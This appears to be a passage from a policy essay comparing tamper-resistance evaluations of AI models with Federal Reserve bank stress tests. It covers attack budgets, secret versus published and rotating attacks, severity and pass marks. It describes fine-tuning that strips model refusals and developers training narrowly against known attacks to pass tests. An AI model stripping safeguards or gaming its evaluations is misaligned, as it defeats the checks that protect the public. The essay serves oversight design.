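The access weight is 1 for a tester with the full weights, 0.7 for one who can fine-tune the model, and 0.2 for one who can only send ordinary prompts. If a developer's own team has an independence weight of 0.3 and works for 1,000 hours with full access, its work counts as 300 hours. A fully independent auditor who works for 500 hours adds 500 hours with full access but only 100 with prompts alone.

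Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, but better numbers wouldn't make the sum suitable for tampering tests. The sum counts five hours of prompting as equal to one hour with the model's weights, yet no amount of prompting would reveal what fine-tuning does to a model. Evaluators should report the hours at each level of access separately.

Government institutes have no product to sell, and they may hold intelligence about attackers that they can't share. They know less than the developer about how the model works, and they often depend on the developer's cooperation. Their priorities can also change with the government. Mehta notes that the US government shifted its Center for AI Standards and Innovation towards standards and innovation in 2025, and that the center cannot require companies to report AI incidents.

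In bank stress tests, the Federal Reserve writes the scenarios and runs its own loss models on data that the banks have to supply. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar division of work for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with predefined limits.

For tampering tests, a government institute could set the attacker's access, money and time, and an auditor could choose and run the attacks. The developer would hand over the model, its training tools and a record of earlier failures. This would keep the developer, which gains most from a pass, from choosing how severe the test is, while still using what it knows.

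### The Federal Reserve's plan to publish its tests

Someone also has to decide how much developers may know about a test in advance. The Federal Reserve recently faced this question over its bank stress tests. It already gave banks the scenarios each February and an outline of its models, but in December 2024 bank trade associations sued for more disclosure, objecting that an opaque test was helping to set their capital requirements.

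The Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of the Board's 21 models, and inviting comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The Board expected outsiders to find errors and banks to plan their lending with more confidence. It thought investors and the public would trust the results more if they could check the methods.

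The Board also listed the drawbacks. It would have to answer public comments before making any material change, so the tests would adapt more slowly to new risks. Banks could move into assets whose risks the models understate. If every bank copied the official models, they would share the same blind spots, a problem the Board calls "model monoculture". It concluded that the benefits justified accepting these drawbacks.

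Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, disagreed. In his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he compared full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. His best evidence is that in the late 2010s some banks bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they offered little real protection because they would have become too expensive to renew as a recession approached.

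The banks used these hedges while the models were still partly secret, so secrecy had not prevented gaming. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by examining the banks. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes the former vice chair Quarles, who said in 2018 that examiners could guard against trades that improve a test result without reducing risk. The episode supports his claim, but examiners acted only after the hedges had improved the banks' test results.

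One part of the proposal limits how much banks can prepare for the test while still making the scenarios public. The Board planned to test banks' balance sheets as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December, and to publish the scenarios only after 30 September, when banks could no longer change the balance sheets being tested. The drawback is that the balance sheets would be a quarter older. For trading positions, the Board would choose a date from a full year instead of a five-month window, which makes it harder for a bank to look safe only on the chosen date.

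### What happened to the proposals

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that nobody can "un-disclose" a published model. He also predicted that the models would drift toward lower loss estimates, because banks would object when a model overstated their losses and stay silent when it understated them. He calculated that new credit, market and operational risk models in the same package would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Board expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

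So far the scenarios themselves show little sign of a ratchet. The Federal Reserve received only five comments, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. It then adopted scenarios substantially similar to those it had proposed, and froze banks' stress-related capital requirements until 2027 (Federal Reserve, 2026). But changes to the models may have made the test milder. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected that the Board had changed several models in ways that reduced severity, without making the changes needed to keep the test realistic.

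In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points in the test, despite $708 billion in losses. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that this was the smallest decline since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020. Publication may have contributed, but one year's result isn't enough to separate its effect from those of the scenario, the new models and the banks' own finances.

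The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Two provisions came from public comment (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). According to a Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The report adds that, from 2028, capital requirements will use the average of a bank's last two annual results.

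Evaluators of tampering could copy the first rule but not the second. An average may describe a bank better than a single result because the bank's finances change from year to year, but a released model's weights never change. If a model has a harmfulness score of 0.2 under last year's attacks and 0.8 under this year's, the average of 0.5 is misleading because attackers can now get 0.8.

### Fixed, secret and rotating attacks

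Publishing a tampering attack carries a risk that publishing a recession scenario doesn't, because somebody can use the attack. Publishing adds little danger when the method is already well known, but the risk is a reason to hold back a new one.

Preparing a model for a published attack isn't necessarily gaming the test. Real attackers can read about the attack too, so a model that has truly learned to resist it is safer, unlike a bank that passes a stress test with a hedge it can't keep. But the result shouldn't be treated as evidence about other attacks. Several defences have held against the attack their developers trained on, then failed when an outsider modified it.

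A fixed set of attacks lets evaluators compare models across years and outsiders repeat the test, but it also becomes outdated. Barr gives the example of the official stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US mortgage companies. The test became formulaic before the financial crisis and missed the companies' growing risks.

Secret attacks are harder to prepare for, but a developer can't challenge a faulty test that it isn't allowed to see. If the grader mistakes gibberish for harmful advice, for example, nobody outside the institute may notice. Outsiders also can't tell whether a secret attack was strong, so they have to trust the institute when it reports a pass. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a developer that learns how an attack broke one model can train the next model against it.

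Rotation is a compromise. Suppose an evaluator draws five attacks at random for each model from a pool of 20, and a developer has trained its model against ten of them while the other ten still work. The chance that the draw includes at least one of the ten that still work is about 98%, so the test would almost always expose the narrow defence. Even a developer that knew the whole pool would have to defend against all 20 attacks. The draw provides no evidence about attacks outside the pool, so the evaluator has to keep adding new ones. Mehta suggests reviewing the categories for incident reports at least once a year, with a faster route for emergencies, and the same timetable might suit a pool of attacks.

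The Federal Reserve's change of date suggests a way to combine openness with surprise. An evaluator could publish the attacker's resources, the scoring method and the pass mark in advance, so that developers can plan and object, but draw the attacks only after the developer has submitted the final weights. Also running two or three fixed attacks on every model would keep the results comparable.

What the result decides affects how much can be kept secret. Barr would rather separate stress tests from capital requirements. He thinks this would remove the legal case for publishing the models and let supervisors try more varied scenarios. According to 鲍, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, likewise argued after the September vote for using the tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

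If a secret test could block a valuable release, AI developers would probably react as the banks did. A government institute might therefore keep its exploratory tests secret, use them to improve a published test, and attach formal consequences only to the published test.

### Matching severity to the decision

A tampering test can inform several decisions, and no single attack strength suits all of them.

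| Decision | Attack to assume | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of false assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the weights | The strongest that plausible attackers could manage over several years | The public goes without a useful open model, at least for a while | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Whether to offer fine-tuning | Small, disguised datasets that could get past the provider's screening | Customers wait or face stricter checks | Harm occurs before the provider closes the account |
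| How well to secure the weights | Heavy retraining by a well-funded thief | The developer overspends on security and slows its own research | A thief gets a more dangerous model than the developer expected |
| Which safeguard to add | A range of budgets wide enough to separate the candidates | The developer discards a useful safeguard | The developer adopts a weak safeguard, which a later test may reveal |

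Testing only whether refusals survive tampering is of limited use in deciding whether to release a model's weights, because determined attackers can be expected to remove the refusals. The harder question is what the model can do once they are gone, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss. The same measurement helps a company decide how much to spend on protecting a closed model from theft. A developer choosing between safeguards can reasonably use whichever attack budgets best separate the candidates, as long as it doesn't then present the winner as safe to release.

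The right severity also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose real attackers would break 40 of 100 models. A mild test passes all 60 sound models and 15 of the others. A harsh test passes 40 of the sound models and two of the others. The next table gives each false alarm, meaning a sound model that fails the test, a weight of 1.

| Test | False alarms | False assurances | Total cost if both errors are equally bad | Total cost if false assurance is 10 times worse |
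|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| Harsh | 20 | 2 | 22 | 40 |

The harsh test is the better choice when a false assurance is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A fine-tuning service with good monitoring might fall below that threshold for minor harms, but an irreversible release of a model with dangerous abilities would almost certainly exceed it. The developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a false assurance, which is another reason the developer should not choose the severity alone.

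Google DeepMind considers stress tests better at establishing vulnerabilities than safety. If so, a successful attack and a pass should carry different weight. One successful attack within the assumed budget can be enough to stop a release. A pass shows only that the evaluator's attacks failed, so a decision to release also needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

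### A failed model cannot raise capital

When a bank does badly in a stress test, the result indicates how much capital it needs. The Federal Reserve calculates a bank's stress capital buffer by adding a year of planned dividends to the fall in its capital ratio during the test. A bank that falls from 12% to 9% and plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets needs a buffer of 3.5%. In the first US test, in 2009, supervisors told ten of 19 institutions to raise $75 billion in total. Barr says nine of the ten found private money within six months, although he also credits the government's promise of support.

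A developer can't simply add a set amount of tamper resistance to a model that fails a tampering test. Filtering the training data can keep some hazardous knowledge out, but it means retraining the model from scratch. Nobody has shown a way to repair refusals so that they survive strong fine-tuning. The developer may have to withhold the weights, restrict access or accept the risk.

Capital absorbs losses from any cause, so a bank that raises capital after a recession test is also better protected against rising interest rates, even if the scenario didn't include them. A defence against fine-tuning, however, may do nothing against an attacker who edits the weights directly. Choosing the wrong scenario is therefore a more serious mistake in a tampering test than in a bank stress test.

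Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that AI agents have no equivalent of capital, and they replace the capital requirement with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. They prove that neither detection nor reversal can replace prevention when a harm is irreversible. This follows fairly directly from their assumption that review can't intercept the harmful action. They study the behaviour of AI agents in finance and elsewhere, not tampering, but the assumption fits the release of weights well, because a developer can't intercept what people do with their own copies.

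The pass mark is also hard to set. All the large banks passed their stress tests in 2026, while strong tampering attacks break nearly every model tested, so either result does little to distinguish the safer banks or models from the rest. Lowering the pass mark until some models pass would only define safety as whatever the best current model achieves.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with models already available avoids this, but developers could abuse it over time. If each new model is allowed to score up to three points higher than the best available one on a test of dangerous skills, ten releases could add 30 points without any single release looking important. Comparing every model with those available on a fixed date would prevent this drift. A regulator could also set an absolute limit on what the tampered model can do, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable,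 which Touzet and colleagues leave to policymakers.

### Proposals that borrow from bank supervision

Mehta's proposal is the most detailed attempt to adapt bank rules to AI. It applies six mechanisms from Basel III, the international rules that followed the financial crisis, to models that companies use internally. One of its measures, the Alignment Robustness Score, rates from 0 to 1 how consistently a model behaves safely under adversarial prompts and during long tasks. Models with low scores face larger "buffers", such as more testing, independent audits, tighter network isolation and slower deployment.

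Graded consequences are useful when every model fails, because they don't require a single pass mark. A model that breaks after 16 steps of fine-tuning could face stricter controls than one that breaks after 1,600. But these controls only work while the company controls the model, and they limit exposure rather than absorb losses as a bank's capital does. A model could also do well on a score based on prompts and tasks and still lose its refusals after brief fine-tuning. An evaluator concerned about theft or dishonest staff would have to include in the score how much fine-tuning it takes to break the model.

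Touzet and colleagues looked at a wider group of industries and found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They argue that AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees, because nobody designs a model's internal workings by hand, and they call for research into systems whose safety people can verify. Until such systems exist, the argument that a model is safe has to rely more on stress tests than it would in those industries.

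### Audit rules and attack severity

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Mehta notes, but the Act sets no attack budget. When a rule leaves the budget open, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own testing procedure even if that procedure assumed the attacker was a hobbyist with $200.

A regulator could close this gap by making companies state the attacker's access, budget and number of attempts. That would work only if companies had to comply. Mehta's scheme for the US would begin as a voluntary pilot, so a company that disliked the assumed attacker could decline to take part.
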